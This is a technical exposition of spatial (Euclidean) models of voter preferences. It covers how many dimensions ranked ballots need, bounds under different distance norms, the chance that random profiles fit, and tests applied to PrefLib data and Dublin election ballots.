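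A profile can need many dimensions even if each voter cares about only one thing. Suppose trains leave a station at ten fixed times every day, and passengers rank them by how long they would have to wait. If ten passengers arrive in the ten different intervals between trains, their rankings follow the same cyclic order, each starting with a different train. Arrival time alone determines each passenger's ranking, but a spatial model needs nine dimensions to reproduce all ten rankings. The ballots are single-peaked on a circle, and a model based on straight-line distances needs many dimensions to represent a circular order of this kind.

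### Three voters and eight alternatives

For three voters and more than three alternatives, the bounds do not settle whether two dimensions are enough or three are needed. Bogomolnaia and Laslier found three ballots over eight alternatives that cannot be represented in two dimensions. Dvořák and colleagues call this profile the *3-8 pattern* and use it to test real ballots. Their version consists of the ballots abcfegdh, gdabecfh and chadefgb, where each letter is an alternative.

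The alternative *e* is fifth on every ballot. What matters is which voters prefer each of the others to *e*:

| Alternative | Voters who prefer it to *e* |
|---|---|
| *a* | All three |
| *b* | First and second |
| *c* | First and third |
| *d* | Second and third |
| *f* | First only |
| *g* | Second only |
| *h* | Third only |

If we draw a circle through *e* centered on each voter, the alternatives inside a voter's circle are exactly those the voter prefers to *e*. The seven other alternatives must therefore lie in seven different regions, each inside at least one circle.

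Three circles can divide the plane into eight regions, but only seven at most if they all pass through one point. One of the seven is the area outside all the circles, which leaves six regions for seven alternatives. If *e* is inside the triangle formed by the voters, for example, there is no place for *a*, because every other point is farther than *e* from at least one voter.

The order among the alternatives above *e*, and among those below it, makes no difference. One can search for the pattern by going through every choice of three voters and one alternative, and noting which of the three prefer each other alternative to it. If all seven combinations in the table turn up for the same choice, the profile does not fit in the plane. Dvořák and colleagues give a running time proportional to *n*³*m*² for the whole search.

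The pattern extends to *d* + 1 voters and $2^{d+1}$ alternatives, which do not fit in *d* dimensions. There is again a central alternative, and for every non-empty group of voters there is one alternative that exactly the members of this group prefer to the central one. To see why this fails, put the central alternative at zero and the voters at $u_1,\dots,u_{d+1}$. Voter *i* prefers an alternative at *y* to the central one exactly when $2y\cdot u_i>\lVert y\rVert^2$. Since there are more voters than dimensions, some numbers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum_i\lambda_iu_i=0$. We can reverse all their signs if necessary, so that their sum is not negative. Now let *y* be the alternative that exactly the voters with positive $\lambda_i$ prefer to the central one. Then

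$$\sum_i\lambda_i\bigl(2y\cdot u_i-\lVert y\rVert^2\bigr)=-\lVert y\rVert^2\sum_i\lambda_i\le 0.$$

But on the left side, the bracket has the same sign as $\lambda_i$ whenever $\lambda_i$ is nonzero, so the sum must be positive. This contradiction rules out the alternative.

As the number of voters grows, this pattern quickly requires too many alternatives to matter in practice. It takes 16 alternatives for four voters and more than a million for twenty. Thorburn and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because they consider so many alternatives implausible with far more than a hundred people, as in a system that recommends products to its users.

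Bulteau and Chen proved that eight is the smallest number of alternatives for which three voters can fail to fit in the plane. They used a computer to check every profile of three different ballots on seven alternatives. Renaming the alternatives can turn the first ballot into abcdefg, which leaves 12,693,241 ways to choose the other two. For each profile, the program placed the three voters at random and then added the alternatives one by one in random order. Each new alternative had to lie in a ring around each voter, farther away than the alternatives that voter ranked above it and closer than those ranked below. The program chose a random point where the three rings overlapped, and started again if there was none.

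The search found positions for every profile, and anyone can check them by computing the distances. If it had failed on a profile, that would not have proved that no positions exist, since another attempt might have succeeded. Profiles with fewer alternatives also fit, because one can delete alternatives from a larger profile. The search does not explain why seven alternatives always fit, and Bulteau and Chen named finding the positions systematically as a goal for further work.

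Together with a result of Bogomolnaia and Laslier's that *d* + 1 voters and *d* + 2 alternatives always fit in *d* dimensions, this gives the following picture for ballots without ties:

| Different ballots | Alternatives | Dimensions needed to fit every such profile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 or more | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 or more | 3 |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 to 15 | 3 or 4 |
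| 4 | 16 or more | 4 |
| *m* or more | *m* | *m* − 1 |

Bulteau and Chen left the range from 6 to 15 alternatives open.

### Other ways of measuring distance

Other measures of distance are sometimes more natural than straight-line distance. Elkind and colleagues suggest that if political issues are independent, a voter may add up the disagreements on each issue. This sum is the *Manhattan distance*, named after the walking distance on a grid of streets. A pessimistic voter might look only at the largest disagreement.

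Changing the measure of distance changes which profiles fit. Suppose *a* is at (10, −1), *b* at (1, 10), *c* at (−10, 1) and *d* at (−1, −10). The Manhattan distances from a voter at (8, 3) are 6, 14, 20 and 22, which gives the ballot abcd. Voters at (−3, 8), (−8, −3) and (3, −8) have the ballots bcda, cdab and dabc. The four cyclic ballots therefore fit in the plane with Manhattan distance, although they need three dimensions with straight-line distance. With straight-line distance, the voter at (8, 3) would rank *d* above *c*.

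Chen, Nöllenburg and colleagues (2022) proved in *Multidimensional Manhattan Preferences* that min(*n*, *m* − 1) dimensions are still enough for every profile with Manhattan distance. They needed new constructions because the earlier one, with an axis for each voter, fails. The Manhattan distance from a voter at *M* on their own axis to an alternative would be *M* plus the sum of that alternative's places on all the ballots, so every voter would be equally far from it. In the example of dabc and dcba, the places of *a*, *b* and *c* each add up to 6, so both voters would be indifferent among the three.

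The new construction corrects one coordinate of each alternative so that the other voters' rankings cancel out. For the same two ballots, it puts the voters at (−4, 0) and (0, −4), and the alternatives *a* at (−2, 12), *b* at (12, 0), *c* at (12, −2) and *d* at (8, 0). The first voter's distances to *d*, *a*, *b* and *c* are then 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the second voter has the same four distances to *d*, *c*, *b* and *a*.

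The same paper also determines which sizes of profile always fit in the plane with Manhattan distance. Neither measure is more permissive than the other:

| Different ballots | Most alternatives that always fit in the plane, straight-line distance | Most alternatives that always fit in the plane, Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any number | Any number |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 3 |

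The ballots abcdef, adfceb and febcad fit in the plane with straight-line distance but not with Manhattan distance. So a result showing that a profile does not fit in two dimensions under one distance measure does not rule out two dimensions under another.

Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in the full version of *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, extended the upper bound of min(*n*, *m* − 1) dimensions to every *p*-norm with *p* at least 1. The *p-norm* measures the distance between two points by raising the difference in each coordinate to the power *p*, adding the results and taking the *p*-th root. Manhattan distance is the case *p* = 1 and straight-line distance is *p* = 2. As *p* grows, the largest difference counts for more, and the bound still holds in the limit, where only the largest difference counts.

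For every *p* above 1, the two original constructions still work, but the voters may have to stand much farther out. A finite *p* requires a distance *M* such that

$$(M+2)^p-(M+1)^p>(n-1)(m^p-1).$$

With two voters and four alternatives, this requires a distance of just over 6 for *p* = 2, about 20 for *p* = 1.5 and about 139,000 for *p* = 1.1. At *p* = 1 the left side is always 1, so no distance is large enough, which is why Manhattan distance needs a separate construction.

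There are many other norms, such as twice the Manhattan distance plus five times the straight-line distance. Zeitlin and Coupette proved that any two ballots fit in the plane under every norm. Their proof fixes the two voters' positions and adds the alternatives in the order of the first voter's ballot. Each new alternative must be farther from the first voter than all the earlier ones, and the second ballot requires it to lie in a particular ring around the second voter. They show that such a point always exists.

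They conjecture that min(*n*, *m* − 1) dimensions are enough under every norm for any number of voters, but this was still unproven when they published their results in 2026. Their proof for two voters does not work for three, because a new alternative would then have to lie in two rings at once, and the rings might overlap only at points too close to the first voter.

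## Why many varied voters exceed a fixed number of dimensions

The bounds on the number of dimensions describe the worst profile of a given size. Large electorates tend towards that worst case because of how hereditary restrictions behave as voters join. A hereditary restriction still holds when ballots are deleted, so a profile that violates it will still violate it however many ballots are added, while a profile that meets it may stop doing so with one more ballot.

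The smallest number of dimensions that fits a profile can rise or stay the same as voters join, but it cannot fall. For example, no single axis fits the four ballots bcade, cdbea, decba and abedc, and adding a fifth ballot cannot change that.

A majority cycle, by contrast, can disappear when more voters join. The ballots abc, bca and cab produce a cycle. Adding two more cab ballots removes it, but the five ballots still don't fit on a line.

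### How many different ballots fit in a space

Suppose the alternatives have fixed positions in the plane. For any two of them, the points equally far from both form a line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. Voters on each side of this line prefer the alternative on that side. The bisectors for all the pairs divide the plane into regions. As with the zones on a line, voters in the same region have the same ballot and voters in different regions disagree about at least one pair, so the number of regions equals the number of different ballots that these positions allow.

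We can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every point where it crosses earlier lines. The total is therefore 1, plus the number of lines, plus, for each crossing point, one less than the number of lines through it.

Four alternatives have six bisectors, one for each pair. The three bisectors for *a*, *b* and *c* meet at one point, because a point equally far from *a* and *b* and from *b* and *c* is also equally far from *a* and *c*. Each of the four sets of three alternatives has such a point. At three other points only two lines cross, such as the bisector of *a* and *b* with the bisector of *c* and *d*. The six lines therefore divide the plane into 1 + 6 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 18 regions, so a spatial model in the plane allows at most 18 of the 24 possible ballots. Some arrangements allow fewer. If the alternatives are at the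 corners of a square, for example, the six bisectors reduce to four lines through the centre, which allow eight ballots.

For *m* alternatives in the plane, the same count gives

$$1+\binom{m}{2}+2\binom{m}{3}+3\binom{m}{4},$$

which for ten alternatives is 1 + 45 + 240 + 630 = 916. In three dimensions the bisectors are planes instead of lines, but they still separate the ballots in the same way. The maximum in *d* dimensions is

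$$\sum_{k=m-d}^{m}|s(m,k)|.$$

Here |*s*(*m*, *k*)| is an *unsigned Stirling number of the first kind*, the coefficient of $t^k$ in the expansion of *t*(*t* + 1)(*t* + 2)⋯(*t* + *m* − 1). For four alternatives the expansion is $t^4+6t^3+11t^2+6t$. Adding the coefficients from the left gives 1 + 6 = 7 ballots on a line, 7 + 11 = 18 in the plane and 18 + 6 = 24 in three dimensions, which is every possible ballot.

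According to Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2022), in *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms*, Bennett and Hays established this formula in 1960. Good and Tideman found it too, in *Stirling numbers and a geometric structure from voting theory* (1977). For ten alternatives it gives:

| Dimensions | Most different ballots | Share of all 3,628,800 rankings |
|---|---|---|
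| 1 | 46 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 916 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 10,366 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 73,639 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 342,964 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,066,644 | 29.4% |
| 7 | 2,239,344 | 61.7% |
| 8 | 3,265,920 | 90.0% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

This gives a quick test. If an election with ten candidates has more than 916 different ballots, no placement of voters and candidates in the plane can reproduce them all. Ballots within the limit may still not fit, though. With four candidates the limit is 18, but the four cyclic ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc don't fit in the plane.

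The share of rankings that a spatial model allows falls quickly as alternatives are added. There are about *m*²/2 bisectors, and in *d* dimensions it takes *d* of them to fix a crossing point, so for a given *d* the number of regions grows in proportion to $m^{2d}$. The number of rankings, *m*!, grows faster than any such power. Going from 10 to 20 alternatives raises the maximum in the plane from 916 to 17,006, but the number of rankings rises to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the plane allows only one ranking in 143 trillion. With 12 or more alternatives, the plane allows even fewer ballots than a single axis does (1,992 against 2,048 for 12), although only the plane permits majority cycles.

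Using Manhattan distance instead of straight-line distance barely changes how many different ballots the plane allows. Escoffier and colleagues prove that the maximum for four alternatives rises from 18 to 19, and that the maximum still grows in proportion to $m^4$. They also found that with Manhattan distance at most four different alternatives can come last, however many there are, while straight-line distance has no such limit. If voters rank five different alternatives last, their ballots cannot fit in the plane with Manhattan distance.

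### Which ballots are missing when the space is one dimension too small

Every set of ballots over *m* alternatives fits in *m* − 1 dimensions, but in *m* − 2 dimensions some ballots are impossible. For each circular order of the alternatives, the *m* ballots that follow it form a cyclic profile, and at least one of them must be impossible. *Ranking patterns of unfolding models of codimension one* (Kamiya, Takemura and Terao, 2010) shows that exactly one is impossible unless the alternatives have special positions. There are (*m* − 1)! circular orders, so (*m* − 1)! rankings are missing, which is one in every *m*. For four alternatives in the plane, these are the six missing ballots.

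The positions of the alternatives determine which six ballots are missing. If *d* is inside the triangle formed by *a*, *b* and *c*, they are the six that put *d* last. *Characterization of Rankings Generated by Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Kamiya and Takemura, 2002) proves the general rule that an alternative surrounded by others can't come last, because at least one of the surrounding alternatives is always farther from the voter.

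When *d* is inside the triangle, all 18 ballots that don't put *d* last are possible, so any profile of four alternatives fits in the plane if some alternative is never last. More generally, any profile of *m* alternatives fits in *m* − 2 dimensions if some alternative is never last.

If the four alternatives are instead the corners of a quadrilateral, other sets of six ballots are missing. Kamiya and colleagues count 28 possible sets of 18 ballots. Four of these arise when one alternative lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, and 24 arise when the alternatives form a quadrilateral.

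### How likely random ballots are to fit

Under impartial culture, these counts give upper limits on the chance that a profile has a given structure. If a set contains a share *p* of all rankings, then *n* random ballots all belong to it with probability $p^n$. The sum of these probabilities over all the sets the structure allows is an upper limit on the chance that all the ballots belong to the same one.

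For single-peakedness with five alternatives, there are 60 axes, counting mirror images as one, and each allows 16 of the 120 rankings. The chance that ten random voters share an axis is therefore at most

$$60\times\left(\frac{16}{120}\right)^{10}\approx 0.000000107,$$

or about one in nine million. The limit is slightly too high because some profiles fit several axes and are counted more than once. Karpov found a formula that corrects for this, and here the exact chance is only 0.15% lower than the limit. His formula also gives the following chances:

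| Random voters | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 36% | 11% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 0.02% | 0.00001% |

*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* concludes, conversely, that if even a very small set of real ballots is single-peaked, this is highly unlikely to be due to chance.

The plane is less restrictive, but with four alternatives, 50 random voters will almost never fit in it. They can fit only if they avoid every complete cyclic pattern, which means that at least one of the four ballots in each of the six circular orders is missing. The chance of this is about one in 740.

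A profile that avoids all these patterns may still not fit. Choosing one missing ballot from each circular order gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, but only 28 of them correspond to positions in the plane. The chance that the 50 ballots fit is therefore at most 28 × (18/24)⁵⁰, or about one in 63,000.

Kamiya and colleagues also counted the possible sets of ballots for five to eight alternatives in *m* − 2 dimensions. The last column of the table, which is based on their counts, shows how many random voters are enough to bring the chance of a fit below 1%.

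| Alternatives | Dimensions | Possible sets of ballots | Share of all rankings in each set | Random voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 28 | 3/4 | 28 |
| 5 | 3 | 365 | 4/5 | 48 |
| 6 | 4 | 11,286 | 5/6 | 77 |
| 7 | 5 | 1,066,037 | 6/7 | 120 |
| 8 | 6 | 347,326,344 | 7/8 | 182 |

So with eight alternatives, fewer than 200 random voters almost always need seven dimensions, the most that any profile of eight alternatives can need.

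### A general bound on the chance of failure

Researchers have also found the exact number of possible sets for a line, but Kamiya and colleagues say the problem is harder in other dimensions. Thorburn and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only for cyclic patterns. A complete pattern of *d* + 2 alternatives rules out *d* dimensions, so the chance that a random profile contains one is a lower limit on the chance that the profile does not fit in *d* dimensions.

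They divide the alternatives into separate groups of *d* + 2, ignoring any left over, and choose one circular order for each group. Let *q* be the probability that *n* random voters between them cast all *d* + 2 rankings that follow the chosen order. How a random ballot ranks one group says nothing about how it ranks another, so the groups are independent, and

$$P(\text{profile is not }d\text{-Euclidean})\ \ge\ 1-(1-q)^{\lfloor m/(d+2)\rfloor},$$

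where the exponent is the number of groups. Their expression for *q* is equivalent to

$$q=\sum_{j=0}^{d+2}(-1)^j\binom{d+2}{j}\left(1-\frac{j}{(d+2)!}\right)^{n}.$$

As the number of voters grows, every term except the first shrinks to zero, so *q* approaches 1. Almost all large profiles therefore cannot fit in any fixed number of dimensions below *m* − 1.

For 50 voters in the plane, *q* is about 0.60. Twenty alternatives form five groups, so at least 98.9% of profiles don't fit. Four alternatives form only one group, so the bound is 60%, although the true figure is above 99.99%. The bound is low because it uses only one of the six circular orders.

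A million voters ranking ten alternatives at random would cast about 874,000 different ballots, which is too many for five dimensions by the count of regions. Cyclic patterns also rule out six and seven dimensions. For any nine of the ten alternatives, each of the 40,320 circular orders has about a 55% chance of appearing in full, so at least one is practically certain to appear. The ballots therefore need at least eight dimensions, and nine are always enough.

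### How far a new ballot is from the nearest one that fits

A model that fails to reproduce a profile exactly might still come close. Finding the best approximation to a whole profile is NP-hard in general, so Thorburn and colleagues consider one additional voter instead. They fit the best *d*-dimensional model to a profile and then draw a new ballot uniformly from all *m*! rankings. The error is the swap distance from this ballot to the nearest one that a voter placed anywhere in the model could cast.

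They conclude that the average error can in some cases be at least 7% of the maximum swap distance. In those cases, the model would get the new voter's preference between two randomly chosen alternatives wrong at least 7% of the time. The result assumes that the original profile has at least as many different ballots as *d* dimensions can hold, and the bound is highest when *d* is far below the numbers of voters and alternatives.

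One step in the proof is doubtful. It assumes that randomly scattered ballots minimize the average distance from other rankings to the nearest ballot, but a well-spaced set makes that distance smaller. With three alternatives, a random ranking is on average 0.67 swaps from the nearer of the ballots abc and cba, compared with 0.87 swaps from the nearer of two different ballots chosen at random.

Their bound also uses an estimate of how many different ballots fit in a given number of dimensions, and this estimate can be far too high. For ten alternatives in the plane, the formula in the full version of their paper gives 13,122 ballots, but the exact maximum is 916.

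A direct count avoids both problems and supports their conclusion. Any ranking of ten alternatives has 1,717 rankings within five swaps of it, including itself. At most 916 × 1,717 = 1,572,772 rankings, or 43% of the total, can therefore be within five swaps of one of the 916 ballots that fit in the plane. The rest, at least about 57%, are six or more swaps from every ballot that fits. Repeating this count for each number of swaps shows that the average error is at least 5.3 swaps out of a possible 45, or 12%. The corresponding minimum is 21% on a line, 7% in three dimensions and 2% in five.

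This argument does not need the condition on the original profile, because once the alternatives have positions in the plane, at most 916 ballots are possible, whatever profile the model was meant to fit. The true errors are probably well above these minimums, which are calculated as if no ranking were close to more than one ballot. For example, the 512 ballots of the caterpillar domain are unusually well spread, but a random ranking is still about nine swaps from the nearest of them, while the same counting argument guarantees only six.

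Thorburn and colleagues apply their results to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which machine-learning systems represent words, users or products as points in space. Recommender systems often rank items by how close they are to a user's point. The paper reports that such systems use up to about 100,000 dimensions, while a large platform can have a billion users and 100 billion items, so distances alone may be unable to reproduce every user's true ranking. Thorburn and colleagues leave open whether the same limit applies when embeddings are the input to a neural network trained together with them. Such a network might rely on something like distance, or it might in effect memorize the exceptions and correct for them.

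### What changes when voters are not uniformly random

Real voters don't choose among all rankings with equal probability, so the chances above can be wrong by a huge factor. Besides impartial culture, *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* considers the *Pólya urn model*, in which later voters tend to repeat earlier ballots. In one version, the first voter's ballot is random, the second voter copies it with probability 1/2, the third copies one of the first two with probability 2/3, and so on. Voters who don't copy choose a ranking at random. Ten such voters share an axis over five alternatives about 30% of the time, compared with one time in nine million under impartial culture. The chance is this high mainly because there is a 38% chance that at most two of the ten choose a ranking at random, and two random ballots share an axis 58% of the time.

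Thorburn and colleagues say they don't know how other distributions would affect their bounds. Their figures for the chance of failure and the error of a new ballot depend on ballots being uniformly random, as do the chances for 10 and 50 voters.

The maximum number of different ballots in *d* dimensions does not depend on how voters chose them. If an election with ten candidates has 917 different ballots, they don't fit in the plane, whether the voters chose at random, followed a party or copied their neighbours. The same is true of a complete cyclic pattern, because both results depend only on which ballots are present.

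Almost all large profiles also fail under many distributions other than impartial culture. This happens whenever voters choose their ballots independently from the same distribution and every ballot in some forbidden pattern has a positive probability. As more voters join, the whole pattern eventually appears, and adding more ballots cannot remove it.

Adding voters can make a Condorcet winner more certain but a shared axis less likely. This happens in the Mallows model, in which ballots cluster around a reference ranking. Suppose the reference ranking is abc and each swap away from it makes a ballot 0.3 times as likely. Then, on average, 55% of voters cast abc and only 6% rank *a* last. With 101 voters, *a* is almost certain to be the Condorcet winner. But the ballots share an axis only if some alternative is never ranked last, and the chance of that is about 0.1%.

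An exact test therefore becomes harder to pass as an electorate grows, even if the voters are no less orderly. Suppose each voter independently has a 99% chance of casting a ballot that fits a certain axis. The chance that every ballot fits is about 90% with ten voters but only about 0.004% with 1,000, although on average 990 of the 1,000 ballots fit.

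## How to judge whether real ballots fit a low-dimensional model

A computer can always determine quickly whether a set of ballots fits a one-dimensional model. For two or more dimensions, no known method can do this quickly for every set of ballots. Ballots from a large election usually don't fit such a model exactly, so it also helps to know how far they are from fitting and whether the misfit affects the majority vote.

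### Why an exact test is hard in the plane

Suppose every voter ranks *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, and those above *e* and *f*, but may order the two members of each pair either way. That allows eight ballots, from abcdef to badcfe. In a two-dimensional model, the order a voter gives each pair determines which side of that pair's perpendicular bisector the voter is on. The three bisectors divide the plane into at most seven regions, so no placement of the alternatives in the plane can produce all eight ballots. Yet all eight are single-peaked on the axis *e c a b d f*.

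When there are more pairs and only some of the possible ballots appear, *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* shows that the ballots fit a two-dimensional model exactly when one can draw lines that produce the required list of regions. Given such lines, one can put the voters in their regions near the centre and the members of each pair at mirror-image points on either side of their line. Placing each pair much farther out than the one before makes all voters rank the pairs in the same order.

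A fast test for ballots would therefore also be a fast test for arrangements of lines. Testing arrangements of lines is known to be as hard as the *existential theory of the reals*, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. The same hardness result holds for testing ballots in any fixed number of dimensions above one.

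In principle, a computer can always determine whether a set of ballots fits a spatial model with a given number of dimensions. Squaring the distances turns each preference into a polynomial inequality, and general methods can check whether all the inequalities can hold at once. However, the running time of these methods can grow exponentially with the number of unknown coordinates.

Even writing down the positions can take too long, because for some profiles that fit in the plane, the number of digits needed to write the coordinates as fractions grows exponentially with the number of voters and alternatives. On a line, it grows only polynomially. There is no finite list of forbidden patterns for either the plane or the line.

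Statistical programs for *multidimensional unfolding* move the points around until some measure of misfit is small, rather than testing whether an exact fit exists. A well-known weakness is that they can place all voters at the centre of a circle and all alternatives on it. Every distance is then equal, so no voter is closer to an alternative they like less, and a measure that counts only such reversals is zero for any ballots. A real fit requires each voter to be strictly closer to whichever of two alternatives they prefer.

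### Five steps for the plane

Hard problems can have many easy cases, and Dvořák and colleagues found that most real profiles are easy to rule out. Their methods suggest the following order of work:

1. Remove alternatives that cannot affect the answer.
2. Count the different ballots. If there are more than the plane can hold, such as 917 for ten alternatives, stop.
3. Search for the 3-8 pattern, a set of three ballots over eight alternatives that cannot fit in the plane. If it occurs, stop.
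4. Apply the hull test described below. If the profile fails, stop.
5. Try to find positions for everyone. If this succeeds, the profile fits.

The first step can remove an alternative that every voter ranks last, because that alternative can be placed far from everything else. It can also remove *b* if there is an alternative *a* such that every voter ranks *a* above *b* and *b* immediately above *c*. Later, *b* can go back very close to *c*, on the side towards *a*. Every voter is closer to *a* than to *c*, so a point a small enough step from *c* towards *a* is closer than *c* to every voter.

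Three alternatives *x*, *y* and *z* can be removed at once if every voter ranks them in the last three places, in the same order as *a*, *b* and *c*. Dvořák and colleagues show in their appendix how to restore them by enlarging the triangle *abc* around the point equally far from its corners. *x*, *y* and *z* go at the new corners once these are farther from every voter than all the other alternatives. Both triangles have the same perpendicular bisectors, so each voter orders their corners in the same way.

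Alternatives that every ballot ranks at the bottom can affect whether a profile fits in the plane if the ballots rank them in different orders. In one profile with four voters and 14 alternatives, the same two alternatives fill the last two places on every ballot, but their order varies. The profile does not fit in the plane, but it would fit without those two.

### The hull test on a small profile

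A rubber band stretched around all the voters' ideal points would outline their *convex hull*. If only one voter prefers *a* to *b*, the bisector of *a* and *b* separates that voter's ideal point from all the others, so the point must be at a corner of the hull.

If two corner voters are the only ones who prefer some alternative to another, a line separates them from everyone else, so they must be next to each other on the band. A corner has only two neighbours, so a profile does not fit in the plane if any voter would have to have three. It also does not fit if some corner voters form a closed ring of neighbours that leaves out another corner voter.

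Take the ballots eabcd, bcdae, cdeab and daebc. These seven comparisons are enough for the test:

| Alternatives | Voters who prefer the first | Voters who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *d* | First | Second, third, fourth |
| *b* and *a* | Second | First, third, fourth |
| *c* and *b* | Third | First, second, fourth |
| *d* and *c* | Fourth | First, second, third |
| *a* and *c* | First, fourth | Second, third |
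| *b* and *d* | First, second | Third, fourth |
| *a* and *e* | Second, fourth | First, third |

Each of the first four comparisons puts a different voter alone on one side, so in the plane the four voters would have to be the corners of a convex quadrilateral. The last three comparisons split the voters two against two in every possible way, so one of them would have to separate opposite corners from the other two. No line can do that, so the ballots do not fit in the plane.

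If *e* withdraws, the last comparison disappears and the cyclic ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc remain. The four voters now form a ring in which each has two neighbours, so the profile passes the hull test. But these ballots need three dimensions, so passing the test does not guarantee that a profile fits.

### How to look for positions

For the fifth step, Dvořák and colleagues give a commercial solver the squared-distance inequalities, with a small margin so that no voter is equally far from two alternatives. Their main improvement was to start by confining all the points to a small box, because the solver can quickly rule out a small box that contains no solution. If it does, they double the size of the box and try again. This method found positions for profiles with up to 24 alternatives and 12 different ballots.

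When the search finds nothing, the profile may still fit, so the paper adds a slower test based on ballots that nobody cast. A straight line from one voter to another crosses the bisectors one at a time, so the plane must also allow at least one ballot that is a single swap from the first voter's and one swap closer to the second's. A program checks whether all these requirements can hold together without exceeding the number of ballots the plane can hold. The slower test typically took more than two minutes on the profiles it settled, compared with about 0.005 seconds for the search for the 3-8 pattern.

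### Results on 7,743 profiles

PrefLib is a public library of preference data. In October 2025 it held 7,743 profiles in which every ballot ranks all the alternatives without ties. Dvořák and colleagues used all their methods and an earlier one by Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová to test whether these profiles fit in the plane. They report that 7,300 do not, 383 do and 60 remain undecided.

| PrefLib collection | Profiles | Do not fit | Fit | Undecided |
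|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports rankings over a season | 3,979 | 3,766 | 193 | 20 |
| Weekly sports rankings | 951 | 951 | 0 | 0 |
| Spotify charts | 642 | 640 | 2 | 0 |
| Mylaps race results | 610 | 584 | 23 | 3 |
| Boxing | 96 | 11 | 56 | 29 |
| All others | 1,465 | 1,348 | 109 | 8 |

The counts of profiles that fit are slightly inconsistent. The paper's comparison of running times lists 424 profiles as small enough to fit whatever the ballots are, which is more than the 383 profiles reported to fit. The difference is too small to change the overall result.

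More than half the profiles come from one collection of sports rankings, so the total is weak evidence about elections. But that collection doesn't explain the result, since 95% of its profiles fail to fit and so do 94% of the rest. A bigger problem is that some ballots don't record a voter's preferences. In the Formula One data, for example, each ballot is the finishing order of a race. Requiring complete rankings also excludes many political elections, in which voters often rank only a few candidates.

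The undecided profiles show that an exact answer can be hard to find even with few ballots or few alternatives. Sixteen of them have three ballots but at least 100 alternatives. The others have at most 17 ballots and 23 alternatives, and one of the smallest has six ballots over six alternatives.

A few stray ballots are enough to make an election fail an exact test, so large elections almost always fail. It is more useful to measure how much would have to change for the ballots to fit the model.

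### Measuring how close ballots are to an axis

Different ways of repairing a profile that has no axis can give very different impressions of the same ballots. In the example of bcade, cdbea, decba and abedc, it is enough to delete the fourth voter. Repairing the profile by deleting alternatives instead means removing at least two, such as *d* and *e*. A third option is to keep every voter and alternative and change the fourth ballot to abcde with three swaps of neighbouring alternatives, so that all four ballots fit the axis *a b c d e*.

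**Deleting voters** measures how many voters share one axis. It works well when a distinct minority sees the contest differently, and identifying those voters may reveal the issue that divides them from the rest. But it treats a ballot with one small slip as a complete failure. If a thousand voters shared an axis but each made one slip in the middle of the ballot, this method could exclude nearly all of them.

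**Swapping ranks** would show, in the same case, that each ballot is only one swap from fitting. It is the natural measure when voters are careless or nearly indifferent between some candidates. The average distance can be small even when a few voters have completely different rankings, so the whole distribution of distances is more informative.

**Deleting alternatives** detects candidates who don't belong on the axis. Voters might rank a local celebrity anywhere, for instance, even though they all agree on the left-to-right order of the party candidates. In a looser version, each voter may ignore different alternatives. Either version always succeeds once only two alternatives remain, so needing to delete seven out of nine is not evidence of structure.

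One can also allow several axes and require each ballot to fit at least one. This may reveal factions that view the field differently, but enough axes can describe any electorate.

Only the first of these measures has a direct consequence for majority voting. Suppose 900 of 1,000 voters share an axis, and among them the median candidate beats each rival by more than 100 votes. The other 100 voters cannot overturn any of these results, however they vote, but they may be able to if one of the margins is only 20 votes.

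### Two axes for Dublin

*Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, by Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, shows how far real political ballots are from fitting a single axis. It studies two constituencies in the 2002 Irish general election, using the 3,800 ballots in Dublin West that ranked all nine candidates and the 3,662 in Dublin North that ranked all twelve.

Finding the axis that fits the most voters is NP-complete, but their search took less than three seconds in both cases. It builds axes from the outside in and abandons a partial axis as soon as too few voters could still fit it. The best axis fitted 109 voters (2.9%) in Dublin West and 14 (0.4%) in Dublin North.

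Repairs helped little. Covering every voter with at least one axis that fits their ballot would require at least 35 axes in Dublin West and 262 in Dublin North, and the search found sets of 447 and 1,452. The ballots are not random, though. A given axis over nine candidates would fit only about three of 3,800 random ballots, and even the best-fitting of the 181,440 axes would fit perhaps a dozen.

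With two axes, the definition of single-peakedness used by Sui and colleagues restricts how a voter ranks two candidates only if one of them lies between the voter's favourite and the other on both axes.

| Candidates ignored on each ballot | Dublin West, voters who fit two axes | Dublin North, voters who fit two axes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| Up to 1 | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| Up to 2 | 99.7% | 93.8% |
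| Up to 3 | 100% | 99.5% |

They conclude that these preferences are nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. But two axes can restrict rankings far less than one does. For example, with nine candidates and the axes *a b c d e f g h i* and *f g h i a b c d e*, the condition restricts only how a voter orders the group containing their favourite, either *a* to *e* or *f* to *i*. As a result, 22% of all possible rankings fit this pair of axes, compared with 0.07% for a single axis.

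In Dublin West, 2.9% of ballots fit one axis, about 40 times the rate for random ballots. With two axes 65.7% fit, but this is only about three times the rate at which random ballots fit the pair above. The voters do have something in common, but the rise from 2.9% to 65.7% is mostly because fitting two axes is a weaker condition. The 47.3% in Dublin North is more impressive, because a similar pair for twelve candidates fits only 4.4% of all rankings.

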